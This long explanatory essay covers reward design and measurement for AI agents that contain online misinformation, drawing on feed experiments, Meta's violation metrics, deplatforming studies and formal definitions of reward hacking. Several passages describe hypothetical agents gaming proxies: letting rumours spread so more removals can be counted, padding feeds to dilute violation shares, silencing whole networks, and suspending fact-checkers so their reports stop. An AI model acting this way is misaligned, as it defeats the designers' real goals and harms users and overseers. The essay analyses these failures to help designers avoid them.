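Finally, an effect that is small per person can matter across a whole country and still be hard to detect. The 0.05 percentage points that Allen and colleagues attribute to flagged links are equivalent to more than 100,000 people changing their minds about vaccination. Suppose 70 per cent of people intend to get vaccinated and researchers ask them a yes-or-no question. To detect a change of 0.05 points at the usual 5 per cent significance level, with the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, they would need about 13 million people in each group. For a change of 2.28 points, they would need about 6,000.

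These objections show that the experiment could have missed a real effect, but they aren't evidence that there was one. Affective polarization was rising in the United States long before social media, it rose fastest among the groups least likely to be online, and it hasn't risen consistently in other countries. This suggests that social media is at most one cause among several. The experiment's main lesson for designers is that they can't take a fall in exposure as a fall in harm, because exposure to untrustworthy sources fell substantially and nobody could show a benefit.

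### Feed experiments on X

Two later experiments, run on X without the company's help, did find changes in attitudes. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and a post with at least four counted as polarizing. The extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds. The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with the feeds altered for the last seven, and 1,256 people completed it.

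Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer polarizing posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the national trend. Moving the posts down also reduced anger and sadness while people were scrolling, though not in the survey afterwards. It had no significant effect on how much people used X, or on how often they liked or reposted, so the platform would probably have lost little by it. The final survey came the day after the experiment, so we don't know how long the extra warmth lasted.

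The effects weren't proportional to the exposures. One group saw 91 per cent fewer polarizing posts than its control group and the other saw 23 per cent more, so if every exposure had the same effect, the reduction should have mattered about four times as much as the increase, but the two effects were nearly equal. This could be chance, because the margins of error are wide. The gain in warmth could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Or the added posts may have had a stronger effect than the ones people usually saw, since the extension took them from other participants' feeds and matched them to the user's politics. In that case, an agent that counted posts would have missed most of what distinguished the two conditions.

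None of these posts had to be false. An agent that watches only for false rumours would have let all of them through.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer an explanation for why removing content on Facebook had so little effect. For about seven weeks in 2023, they paid US users of X to stay on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts sorted by time. The final sample was 4,965 people. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions to the right. These users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues important to Republicans, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky positively. People who switched the other way showed no comparable change. Neither switch significantly affected affective polarization.

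Gauthier and colleagues trace this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off, so the chronological feed still showed the activists' posts. Turning off a source of influence doesn't necessarily undo its earlier effects, and the Facebook users whose feeds had reshares removed had been seeing them for years.

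The asymmetry may also arise because the minority who had opted out of X's default algorithm react to it differently from everyone else. Gauthier and colleagues assigned the new feeds at random, but people had chosen their original feeds themselves. The data on followed accounts make the paper's explanation more plausible, but don't exclude this alternative.

If the effects of exposure persist, timing would matter for a containment agent. For example, if early exposures lead people to follow new accounts and late ones don't, preventing an early exposure does more good than preventing a late one, even though each lowers the exposure count by one.

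### Counting violations and asking users

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes the "prevalence" of content that violates its rules, roughly the share of content views that go to such posts. This measure differs greatly from users' own accounts of their experience. At a Senate hearing in November 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal contrasted a figure that put bullying and harassment at 0.08 per cent of content with a finding that 11 per cent of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had experienced bullying in the past week (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023).

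Both figures can be true, because one is a share of views and the other is a share of people, though Blumenthal presented this as evidence that the company was hiding the problem. If 0.08 per cent of posts are bullying and a teenager sees 150 posts in a week, the chance of seeing at least one bullying post is 1 − 0.9992¹⁵⁰, or about 11 per cent. At 1,000 posts a week it is 55 per cent, and the participants in Piccardi and colleagues' study saw more than that, an average of 158 a day. (The 11 per cent matches the share of people only by coincidence, because seeing a bullying post isn't the same as being bullied.) A tiny share of views can therefore affect a large share of users, and an agent trained to reduce the share of views could improve its score by adding harmless posts to the feed.

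The 11 per cent came from the hearing's witness, Arturo Bejar, who led safety engineering at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and advised Instagram's well-being team from 2019 to 2021. The Record reported that the team had surveyed about 238,000 users on their previous week. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, Bejar (2023) told the senators that 51 per cent of respondents had a negative experience on Instagram every week, that only 1 per cent of those people reported the content, and that only 2 per cent of those reports led to its removal. Out of a million users, 510,000 would have a bad experience, 5,100 would report it and about 100 would get the content removed. An agent that learned from reports would therefore have data on only 1 per cent of these bad experiences, or 0.02 per cent if it learned from removals.

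Better enforcement of the rules wouldn't close most of this gap. Bejar testified that during his first period at the company, well over 90 per cent of the issues users reported broke no rule. In half of the cases teenagers rated as most intense, the content looked harmless to outside observers. A comment about someone's weight might be banter to one reader and part of a year of bullying to another. In the harm formula, effect and severity depend on the person as well as the item, but a classifier that reads only the post has no information about the person. Even obvious harm can fall outside the rules. Fortune (2023) reports that sending a child vulgar sexual messages doesn't necessarily violate Instagram's policies.

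Surveys have problems of their own. The research team first found that 24.4 per cent of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, then revised the figure to 13 per cent. For bullying, Bejar's written testimony gives 21.8 per cent from the initial data, about twice the figure he gave at the hearing. A figure that can fall by about half when re-examined is an unreliable training target, although even the lower figures are far higher than the violation count would suggest. Surveys also record what people felt but do not establish what the platform caused.

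Meta disputes much of this. At a trial in New Mexico in early 2026, a lawyer for the company told the jury that Meta had repeatedly warned users that harmful content gets past its safeguards, and that it "did not deceive anyone" (Bloomberg Government, *Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial*, 2026). Bryce Bartlett, a Meta vice president, rejected earlier testimony that the company's leaked studies show bullying and other harmful posts are common on Instagram. He also denied any causal link between social media use and teenagers' mental health problems (Swift, *Meta VP disputes link between social media, teen mental health*, 2026).

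In August 2026, New Mexico's First Judicial District Court ruled mostly for the state in its case against Meta. The court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) held that Meta's platforms had substantially contributed to a youth mental health crisis, and ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund to address it. The court also found that Meta's violation reports don't adequately inform the public about the risks. It relied partly on expert witness Nathaniel Lubin, who testified that the reports measure the company's compliance with "its own ability to detect problems" and not how common the problems are. If Lubin is right, the count omits harm that Meta's systems don't recognise, and an agent trained on the count would have no incentive to look for it.

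Three of Meta's experts told the court that studies don't definitively establish that social media causes mental health harms. The court considered their analysis too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together. That is a reasonable way to decide whether a company should pay for treatment, but it doesn't provide the effect of one exposure on one person, which the formula requires. Most of the evidence concerned overall time on social media, design features such as infinite scroll, and contact between children and predatory adults.

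Bejar repeated his criticisms that same month in a federal trial that several other states had brought against Meta. When Meta's lawyer asked whether he had solved any of the safety problems he had worked on, he said that none had been solved, according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026).

### Who decides what counts as harmful

Researchers can measure exposure and, with more difficulty, estimate effect. But severity is a matter of judgement, and people disagree about it. No experiment can establish how bad it is that someone decides against a vaccine or dislikes the other party.

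At the 2023 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley supported Bejar's complaints about sexual advances towards children, but objected that Facebook had spent money and staff on monitoring posts about vaccine efficacy and had taken down a Missouri parent's post about a school board meeting. He regarded this as censorship of lawful speech. Allen and colleagues measure harm as a fall in vaccination intentions, and many of the posts Hawley wanted to protect are probably the kind that lower those intentions.

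The newspaper story about the doctor makes the disagreement harder to settle, because the death was real. The headline implied that the vaccine was to blame, but the article said the cause was uncertain. An agent that reduced the story's reach might have led to more vaccinations, but it would also have kept an accurate report of a possible side effect from people deciding whether to take the vaccine. Rand, one of the study's three researchers, told MIT Sloan that there is an "inherent tension" between reducing harm and letting people express themselves, and that estimates like theirs let companies quantify one side of it.

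Political effects are even more contentious. Readers of Gauthier and colleagues could see the shift towards Republican priorities as harmful, as an improvement or as none of the platform's business, depending on their politics. Piccardi and colleagues took their eight features from earlier research on threats to democracy that both parties might recognise. But one feature is opposition to bipartisanship, and a voter who thinks the other party's programme is dangerous may have good reasons to oppose compromise with it.

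Using the infection rate doesn't avoid this judgement, since giving every item and every person the same weight is also a choice about severity. Following a platform's written rules moves the choice to whoever writes them. Bejar would leave more of it to users. He proposes asking teenagers whether they received an unwanted advance in the past week, arguing that they will know, whatever the message said. That works well for unwanted contact, because the recipient decides what is unwanted, but less well for a false health claim, because people who believe the claim won't report it as a bad experience. When users do complain, the people they report often see things differently. In Bejar's earlier work at Facebook, 90 per cent of people whose posts were reported said they hadn't meant to upset anyone.

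## Three ways a containment reward can be wrong

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes three kinds of error: misweighting, where the reward measures the right things but gives them the wrong weights; ontological misspecification, where it measures the wrong thing; and scope misspecification, where it measures the right thing in too few places. The paper's example is an agent that controls some of the cars on a road network, whose designers want short commutes and low carbon emissions. The reward is misweighted if it penalises emissions too lightly, and ontologically misspecified if it measures average speed instead of commuting time. Its scope is wrong if it covers only highways, since the agent can then push congestion onto local streets.

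To see the same errors in containment, suppose the designers' true objective were simply

$$U = -\sum_{i} (m_i + p\, w_i).$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if person $i$ ends up misinformed and $w_i$ is 1 if the agent wrongly blocks that person. The weight $p$ is how bad it is to wrongly block someone compared with someone ending up misinformed. The sum covers everyone the agent's actions affect, on any platform and at any time. A reward with the wrong weights uses a different $p$. One with the wrong concept replaces $m_i$ with something else, such as the number of posts removed. One with the wrong scope leaves some people out of the sum or stops counting too soon.

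### The price of a wrongly blocked account

In an invented network of 1,000 accounts, 10 start out misinformed, and the rumour reaches another 390 if nobody intervenes. The agent wrongly blocks an account if the rumour would never have reached it, so it can wrongly block at most 600. The table gives the penalty for four policies. The penalty is the number of misinformed accounts plus a weight times the number of wrongly blocked accounts.

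| Policy | Misinformed | Wrongly blocked | Penalty at price 1 | At price 0.15 | At price 0.05 | At price 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block nobody | 400 | 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Targeted blocking | 100 | 20 | 120 | 103 | 101 | 100 |
| Broad blocking | 36 | 340 | 376 | 87 | 53 | 36 |
| Block everyone else | 10 | 600 | 610 | 100 | 40 | 10 |

With a blocking penalty of 1, the agent does best with targeted blocking. Below 0.2 it switches to broad blocking, and below 0.1 it blocks every account that doesn't already hold the rumour. At zero, silencing the network is optimal, because then only the 10 accounts that started out misinformed are misinformed.

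Targeted blocking is best for any penalty between 0.2 and 15, so these designers could be wrong about the penalty by a large factor without changing the agent's behaviour. But the agent incurs no penalty for blocking the 390 accounts that the rumour would have reached, although their owners also can't post about anything else.

The same shift appears in decisions about single accounts. Suppose the rumour would reach a given account with probability $q$. Blocking it prevents $q$ misinformed accounts on average and wrongly blocks $1-q$, so the agent gains by blocking whenever

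$$q > p(1-q), \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{p}{1+p}.$$

With a penalty of 1, the agent blocks accounts that are more likely than not to receive the rumour. With a penalty of 0.1, it blocks accounts with a 10 per cent chance of receiving it, and with no penalty, it blocks accounts with any chance above zero. The threshold is lower if blocking an account also protects its neighbours.

Muppasani and colleagues' six rewards set this price at zero, which does little damage while their agents only send people accurate information. If a designer kept one of those rewards and replaced informing with blocking, every increase in the budget would improve the infection rate and bring the agent closer to silencing everyone. (Pan and colleagues class a reward that leaves out a cost entirely as having the wrong concept, so a price of exactly zero is a borderline case.)

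Facebook's removal of vaccine misinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic gives some idea of how often real enforcement also removes provaccine pages. *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues, 2023) followed 114 antivaccine and 102 provaccine pages. By the end of February 2022, 37 of the antivaccine pages and 12 of the provaccine pages had been removed. A provaccine page can break other rules, so the 12 removals aren't necessarily mistakes. If they all were, and removing an antivaccine page earned one point, the total reward would be positive for any penalty below about 3 points per provaccine page removed.

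### Counting removals in place of results

Counts of enforcement actions make a poor reward, although TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from a professional association for trust and safety workers, describes them as "cheap and easy to create". Suppose that an agent earns one point per removal and that 500 accounts are about to repost a rumour. The agent earns one point if it deletes the original immediately, but 501 if it waits for the reposts and then deletes the original and all the copies, so the reward favours letting the rumour spread first.

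Even without such an incentive, a count of removals gives the same credit for a late removal as for an early one. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) tracked Facebook posts by 2,551 US news publishers and influencers around the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Posts typically received 90 per cent of their engagement (likes, shares, comments and other reactions) within 30 hours. In the weeks before the attack, removed posts had been up for a median of 21 hours, and removing them prevented an estimated 21 per cent of the engagement they would otherwise have had. From 12 January, 1,416 older posts disappeared, which would have earned 1,416 points for an agent given one point per removal but prevented less than 1 per cent of the posts' engagement.

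The 21 per cent may be too low, because the data could miss posts that lasted less than a day, and removing those prevents the most engagement. Goldstein and colleagues also could not distinguish Facebook's removals from publishers' own deletions. In *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025) have since proposed scoring moderation by "prevented dissemination", which compares a removed post's spread with the spread it would probably have reached.

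The Facebook vaccine study shows how far activity and outcome can diverge over a longer period. In November 2020 Facebook removed one of its largest antivaccine pages. In December it said it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, and in February 2021 it extended the policy to all vaccines. Broniatowski and colleagues evaluated these measures with a comparative interrupted time series. They fitted a statistical model to a year of weekly data from before the removals, forecast what would have happened without the removals, and compared the forecast with the data up to February 2022. They did the same for provaccine pages and groups, which the policy didn't target. An outside event such as news of a vaccine trial should affect both antivaccine and provaccine pages, so the difference between their changes is better evidence of the policy's effect than either change alone.

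| Measure, as a percentage of the forecast | Antivaccine | Provaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on pages | 49 | 72 |
| Posts in groups | 32 | 115 |
| Engagement with pages | 73 | 78 |
| Engagement with groups | 133 | 109 |

There were many fewer antivaccine posts than forecast, but engagement with them did not clearly fall. In groups, there were about a third as many posts as forecast, but total engagement was a third higher than forecast, so the average post drew roughly four times as much engagement as expected.

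The remaining content was also worse in several respects. On antivaccine pages, the odds that a post was about severe reactions to COVID-19 vaccines were 41 per cent above the earlier trend, and the odds that it was about alternative medicine were 32 per cent above. The odds that a post linked to a politically polarised website rose by 35 per cent on pages and 51 per cent in groups. Links to sources with a poor record of accuracy became more common in groups. On pages they were no more common overall, but users engaged with them much more.

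The design is weak here because the forecasts rest on a year when nobody in the general public could get a COVID-19 vaccine, and the rollout began just as the policy did. Engagement with antivaccine content might have risen much further without the removals, and posts about severe reactions would have become more common under any policy. The provaccine comparison corrects for this only if the rollout affected both sides equally, and the sample had just eight provaccine groups.

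The estimates also vary in precision. Engagement with antivaccine pages could plausibly have been anywhere from 28 to 190 per cent of the forecast, so a large fall is possible. The estimate for antivaccine groups is more precise, and it makes a fall in engagement of more than about 6 per cent, relative to the change in provaccine groups, implausible. Broniatowski and colleagues had no data on private spaces. They also measured engagement rather than exposure, so their figures include hostile comments and leave out people who read a post without reacting.

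How much good the removals did is therefore uncertain. The number of removals is still a poor reward, because Facebook would have recorded the same number whether the policy worked or failed.

Broniatowski and colleagues think people who wanted antivaccine content found it elsewhere. Their simulation fitted the later data best when removals sent the audience to the remaining pages and groups. Links to BitChute, Rumble and Gab, which have looser rules than the main platforms, became about three times as common.

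### When the audience moves elsewhere

A reward that covers only the original platform counts it as a success when users leave for another site. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) studied two Reddit communities that moved to their own websites. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate, in November 2017, and stopped most members of the pro-Trump forum r/The_Donald from posting in February 2020. The researchers compared 120 days on Reddit before each measure with 120 days on the new site.

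On Reddit alone, activity in both communities fell by almost 100 per cent. With the new sites included, daily posts fell at the time of the move by an estimated 55 per cent of the earlier average for the Trump community and 73 per cent for the incel one. Both also attracted fewer newcomers. The people who moved had been unusually active on Reddit, and those the researchers could match by username posted less than before.

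These percentages describe a sudden drop relative to each community's earlier trend. The raw totals for the full 120 days are less reassuring:

| | Users before | Users after | Posts before | Posts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump community | 80,002 | 38,510 | 2.95 million | 2.67 million |
| Incel community | 18,088 | 2,270 | 358,000 | 411,000 |

Posts fell by only 10 per cent in the Trump community and rose by 15 per cent in the incel one. The incel forum had been growing quickly before the ban, and its successor grew too. The Trump site became much busier after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found no recovery when they left out the weeks that followed. A designer could therefore report a large fall or almost none, depending on the period and the comparison.

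Toxicity rose in the Trump community, but the incel community showed no significant change. The researchers used software to score how rude or disrespectful posts were when they mentioned the community's favourite targets, such as Democrats. In the Trump community, the toxic share of these posts rose by 0.9 percentage points, or 42 per cent of its earlier average. Matched users also became more toxic, so the rise wasn't only due to milder members staying behind.

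It is hard to say whether the move increased or reduced the total amount of toxic material. If the 42 per cent increase applied to every post in the Trump community, a 55 per cent fall in posting would mean about a third fewer toxic posts, but a 10 per cent fall would mean 28 per cent more. The 28 per cent figure is probably too high, because the toxic share gradually declined over the following months.

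Other cases suggest that activity need not fall at all. Parler, a social network popular with the far right, was offline for about six weeks after Amazon stopped hosting it following the Capitol attack. In *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) compared Parler users with similar people who used other fringe sites. Their data covered what people in two large panels visited, so it included people who read without posting. On mobile devices, the shutdown lowered a Parler user's chance of visiting Parler on a given day by 17.6 percentage points and raised their chance of visiting another fringe site by 15.9 points. An agent rewarded for reducing visits to Parler would have appeared very successful, even though Parler users' overall use of fringe sites didn't change significantly.

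Something similar happened after internet companies cut off Kiwi Farms, a forum associated with harassment, in 2022. According to *No Easy Way Out* (2023), the forum and its Telegram channels together sometimes carried more messages than the forum alone had before.

Bans on individuals provide evidence in the other direction. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) examined 165 bans affecting 101 influencers. It measured attention through Google searches and Wikipedia page views, which don't depend on where an influencer goes next, and compared banned influencers with others banned later. After 12 months, attention was down by an estimated 63 per cent on Google and 43 per cent on Wikipedia. The effect was roughly 60 per cent smaller for the best-known third of influencers.

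These results are compatible if committed followers move and casual ones don't. A banned influencer loses the people who came across them in a mainstream feed, whereas Parler's users had already sought out a fringe site and knew of others. The influencer study could also miss followers who became more devoted, because searches and page views reflect public curiosity more than the habits of a small group on Telegram.

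Adding one more platform to the reward solves only part of the problem, because the designer still has to choose what to count there. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, looked at activity on Voat, a Reddit-like site, around several Reddit bans. In the Voat communities linked to r/FatPeopleHate, activity rose from 180 interactions in the 90 days before the ban to 46,750 in the 90 days from the ban onwards, while the share of messages about moving between platforms fell from 3.8 to 0.6 per cent. Those shares imply that the number of such messages rose from about 7 to about 260, so an agent that monitored the share would have measured a decrease when the number had increased. Ahmed didn't match individual users, so the figures can't show how many of the new arrivals came from Reddit. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*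 followed users who migrated from r/FatPeopleHate and one other community, and found that they generally posted less on Voat than on Reddit.

Scope can also be too narrow within a single platform. Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed more than 400 million tweets about vaccines. After Twitter began removing vaccine misinformation in December 2020, the most prominent US vaccine sceptics produced a smaller share of tweets than forecast. Over the same policy period, the share from all sceptical communities rose from roughly 25 to 60 per cent of the tweets in the sample. A reward based on the prominent accounts would have missed this increase. Some of the increase may reflect vaccine supporters losing interest as the rollout ended.

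The Twitter data also show the danger of ending an evaluation too early. In the first ten weeks, the prominent sceptics got 7 per cent fewer retweets per follower than forecast, and the sources they linked to became slightly more reliable. In March 2021, Twitter added escalating penalties for repeat offenders. From then until late 2022, retweets per follower were 40 per cent above the forecast and the sources were less reliable than expected. Broniatowski and colleagues do not say that the policy caused these changes, but it would have looked much better in an evaluation that ended in February 2021 than in one that ran to late 2022.

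### Four problems that are not misspecification

An agent can fail for reasons other than a wrong reward, and the remedies differ.

- Noisy measurement means random error in the count. A classifier might label some accounts as misinformed by mistake and miss about as many others, so that the infection rate is unreliable at any one step but right on average. More data help with this. They don't help if the classifier consistently misses false claims in one language, because then the reward leaves those claims out and has the wrong scope.
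- Weak optimisation means that training fails to find a policy that scores well, as happened with the R0 agent on the Karate Club network. One check is to take a policy known to do less harm and score it on the reward. If it scores higher than the trained policy, training is at fault, and if it scores lower, the reward is.
- A policy can fail in new conditions even though the reward is correct, which researchers often call goal misgeneralisation. An agent that trained on rumours spread by well-connected accounts might keep blocking such accounts after deployment, including a health agency that is posting corrections. The reward would penalise this properly, but the agent has stopped learning from it.
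- Tampering means that the agent interferes with the measuring device. If the infection rate depends on reports from fact-checkers, an agent with the power to suspend accounts could lower the rate by suspending the fact-checkers.

Writers use these terms differently, particularly "tampering". Pan and colleagues' survey of reward hacking includes agents with faulty sensors, whether or not the agent caused the fault. The difference matters in practice for a containment agent, because correcting the penalty for a wrongful block would not protect the fact-checkers' reports from tampering. Protecting them requires putting the reports, and the accounts that make them, beyond the agent's control.

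## How optimising a proxy can make the outcome worse

A misspecified reward doesn't always lead to a worse outcome. R4 can give a higher return to a policy that leaves more accounts misinformed, yet the agent that Muppasani and colleagues trained on it did about as well as any other. Researchers have proposed two formal definitions of when a proxy becomes dangerous to optimise, which lead to very different conclusions about containment rewards.

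### Proxies that never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. Write $J_P(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ on the proxy and $J_T(\pi)$ for its expected return on the true reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

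$$J_P(\pi) < J_P(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi').$$

In other words, moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ improves the score and worsens the outcome. Ties don't count.

If wrongly blocking an account is as bad as misinforming one, the true penalties of the four blocking policies from the previous section are 120 for targeted blocking, 376 for broad blocking, 400 for blocking nobody and 610 for blocking everyone else. A proxy that counts only misinformed accounts is hackable, because switching from targeted to broad blocking lowers the count from 100 to 36 but raises the true penalty from 120 to 376.

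Suppose the designers replace the count with a target. The agent earns one point if it ends with fewer than 150 misinformed accounts and fewer than 100 wrongly blocked ones, and nothing otherwise. Only targeted blocking earns the point. This proxy is crude, since it scores blocking nobody the same as blocking everyone, but it never ranks a worse policy above a better one, so it is unhackable on these four policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking.

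The guarantee no longer holds if the agent can choose at random. Suppose it uses targeted blocking in one outbreak out of ten and blocks everyone else in the other nine. Its average proxy score is 0.1, and its average true penalty is 0.1 × 120 + 0.9 × 610 = 561. Always blocking broadly gives a proxy score of 0 but a much lower penalty of 376, so switching from it to the random mixture would raise the proxy score while doing more harm.

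Skalse and colleagues show that nearly every proxy fails in this way:

1. If a proxy is unhackable, some policy is best on both rewards and some policy is worst on both. Here, targeted blocking is best and blocking everyone else is worst.
2. Let the agent choose the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst one otherwise. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, the expected return on each reward rises in a straight line from its lowest value to its highest.
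3. Any other policy therefore matches one mixture on the true reward and one mixture on the proxy. Broad blocking matches $\lambda \approx 0.48$ on the true reward and $\lambda = 0$ on the proxy.
4. If those two values differ, every mixture between them beats the policy on one reward and loses to it on the other. The mixture with $\lambda = 0.1$ is an example.

A proxy can escape only if the two values agree for every policy, which means that it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The other way out is for one of the two rewards to be constant. A constant proxy never favours a worse policy because it never favours any policy, so an agent can't learn anything from it. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case, but its theorem allows both.)

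This argument covers agents that pick a policy at random once, at the start. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for agents that randomise separately at every step. They also prove it for sets that contain only policies scoring close to the maximum, so ruling out badly trained agents doesn't make a proxy safe.

The definition of an unhackable reward is strict even without random choices. Suppose a platform has 1,000 accounts that matter equally, and the agent can protect any set of them. A reward that leaves out one account is unhackable, but a reward that leaves out two is hackable even if it measures the other 998 perfectly, because protecting a single counted account scores more than protecting both of the omitted ones.

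Few designers could meet that standard, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It also counts reversals that hardly matter in practice. For example, a proxy is hackable if it gives a low score to some elaborate strategy that would do a great deal of good, even though training would probably never find that strategy. Hackability depends on which pairs of policies exist, but a designer also needs to know which of those policies an agent is likely to reach.

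### Hacking relative to a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from how people choose rewards. Designers picture the way a system normally behaves and pick a measurement that rises and falls with what they want. Laidlaw and colleagues represent that normal behaviour with a base policy, a known and acceptable way of acting with which designers can compare a trained agent. A reward $P$ counts as a proxy for the true reward $T$ if the two have a positive correlation over the situations and actions that the base policy produces:

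$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{P - \bar{P}}{\sigma_P} \cdot \frac{T - \bar{T}}{\sigma_T}\right] > 0.$$

Here $\bar{P}$ and $\bar{T}$ are the average rewards under the base policy, and $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_T$ are their standard deviations. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ that has been optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy did:

$$J_T(\pi) < J_T(\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

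This applies to the blocking example if each outbreak is treated as a single decision. Suppose a platform's moderators blocked nobody in half of all past outbreaks and used targeted blocking in the other half. Without blocking, 400 accounts were misinformed and the true penalty was 400. With targeted blocking, 100 were misinformed and the penalty was 120, so the moderators' average penalty was 260. With only two kinds of outbreak in the records, the correlation between misinformed accounts and the penalty is exactly 1, and anyone who studied them would conclude that the number of misinformed accounts is an excellent proxy. An agent that minimises this number blocks everyone else and incurs a penalty of 610. The moderators never blocked widely, so their records don't show the penalty for doing so.

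Skalse and colleagues' definition doesn't capture this sequence, in which a measurement works well on familiar behaviour and fails once an agent optimises it. It classes the count as hackable, but it would do the same for a reward for misinforming people. Laidlaw and colleagues exclude a reward for misinforming people because it correlates negatively with the true reward. Under their definition, hacking occurs only if the agent does worse than the moderators. If training stopped once the agent had learned targeted blocking, its penalty would be 120, well below the moderators' 260, so no hacking would have occurred. The count would still be hackable under both definitions, because an agent that trained for longer could do worse than the moderators.

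However, a poor base policy makes the threshold too lenient. If the moderators had acted in one outbreak out of twenty, their average penalty would be 386. An agent that blocked broadly would count as an improvement, with a penalty of 376, despite wrongly blocking 340 accounts in every outbreak. Calculating the correlation also requires measuring the true reward for at least some of the base policy's actions. This is easy in a simulator that has a formula for the true reward, but hard when the true reward is a reduction in harm.

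Laidlaw and colleagues checked their definition in five settings, including simulated traffic, a simulated pandemic and a chatbot. In all five, the proxy was positively correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and an agent that optimised the proxy without restraint did worse than the base policy.

### A penalty on emotional posts

Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender that penalises emotional posts, an example of containment that relies on a proxy correlated with falsehood. The recommender draws on 4,000 statements from social media and news sources, half of them true and half false. A language model scored each statement from 0 to 1 on a combination of fear, disgust, anxiety, shock, negativity and subjectivity. False statements averaged 0.537 and true ones 0.379.

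In the network of 100 users, the 76 per cent fall in false items came at a penalty weight of 2.5. Beyond a weight of 3, the share of false items slowly rose again. The formula for the recommender's best one-step choice suggests a possible reason. Users start with an average emotional intensity of about 0.78, while the ideal post has an intensity of about 0.22 at a weight of 2.5 and about 0.12 at 5.5, the highest weight tested. Raising the weight therefore removes shocking posts but also pushes the recommender towards the least emotional statements available, some of which are false.

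Pagan and colleagues give two slightly different reasons for the rise. In one passage they suspect that the language model misclassified false statements that were emotionally neutral. In another they attribute the rise to the statements' neutral wording. A better language model would help only in the first case, because even a perfect measure of emotion would give a low score to a false statement that really is neutral, and the recommender would show it.

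Pagan and colleagues describe the rise as slight and give no figure for it in their text. Each run lasts 100 steps with one recommendation per step, so the rise could be only a handful of posts. It also isn't reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' standard if the base policy is a recommender that only maximises engagement, because the share of false items stayed far below that recommender's. A more practical concern is that the best weight varied. In a second network of six users, one of whom held a fixed and extreme position, a weight of about 1 gave the best result, a fall of around 70 per cent.

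These results come from a simulation in which the 4,000 statements stayed the same however heavily the controller penalised them. On a real platform, people who write false posts could notice that emotional ones no longer reach anybody.

### When authors adapt

In an invented example, a feed has 100 posts. Forty are loud and false, 10 are calm and false, 20 are loud and true, and 30 are calm and true. The platform wants readers to see fewer falsehoods, but it can't check every claim, so it trains an agent to minimise the number of loud posts shown. The agent learns to hide all 60 loud posts. Later, the people who wrote 30 of the loud false posts rewrite them in a calm tone.

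| Stage | False posts shown | True posts shown | False share | Loud posts shown (the proxy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent acts | 50 | 50 | 50% | 60 |
| Agent hides loud posts | 10 | 30 | 25% | 0 |
| Authors rewrite 30 posts | 40 | 30 | 57% | 0 |

The proxy is zero in the last two rows, so the platform's dashboard would show no change even though the false share more than doubled. Readers now see a higher proportion of falsehoods than they did before the agent existed.

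Whether readers are worse off depends on how much they read. Someone who reads the whole feed still sees fewer false posts than at the start, 40 instead of 50. But most people read only part of it. Someone who reads 20 posts would have seen 10 false ones at the start, 5 after the agent began hiding loud posts, and between 11 and 12 after the rewriting.

The result also depends on who adapts. The false share rises above its original 50 per cent only if users rewrite more than 20 of the 40 loud false posts. If they rewrote 30 of those, and people who post true stories adapted at the same rate and rewrote 15 of their 20 loud posts, the false share would be 47 per cent. The proxy backfires when people who spread falsehoods work harder at getting past the agent than honest users do. That seems likely for an organised campaign, but less likely for someone who believes a false story.

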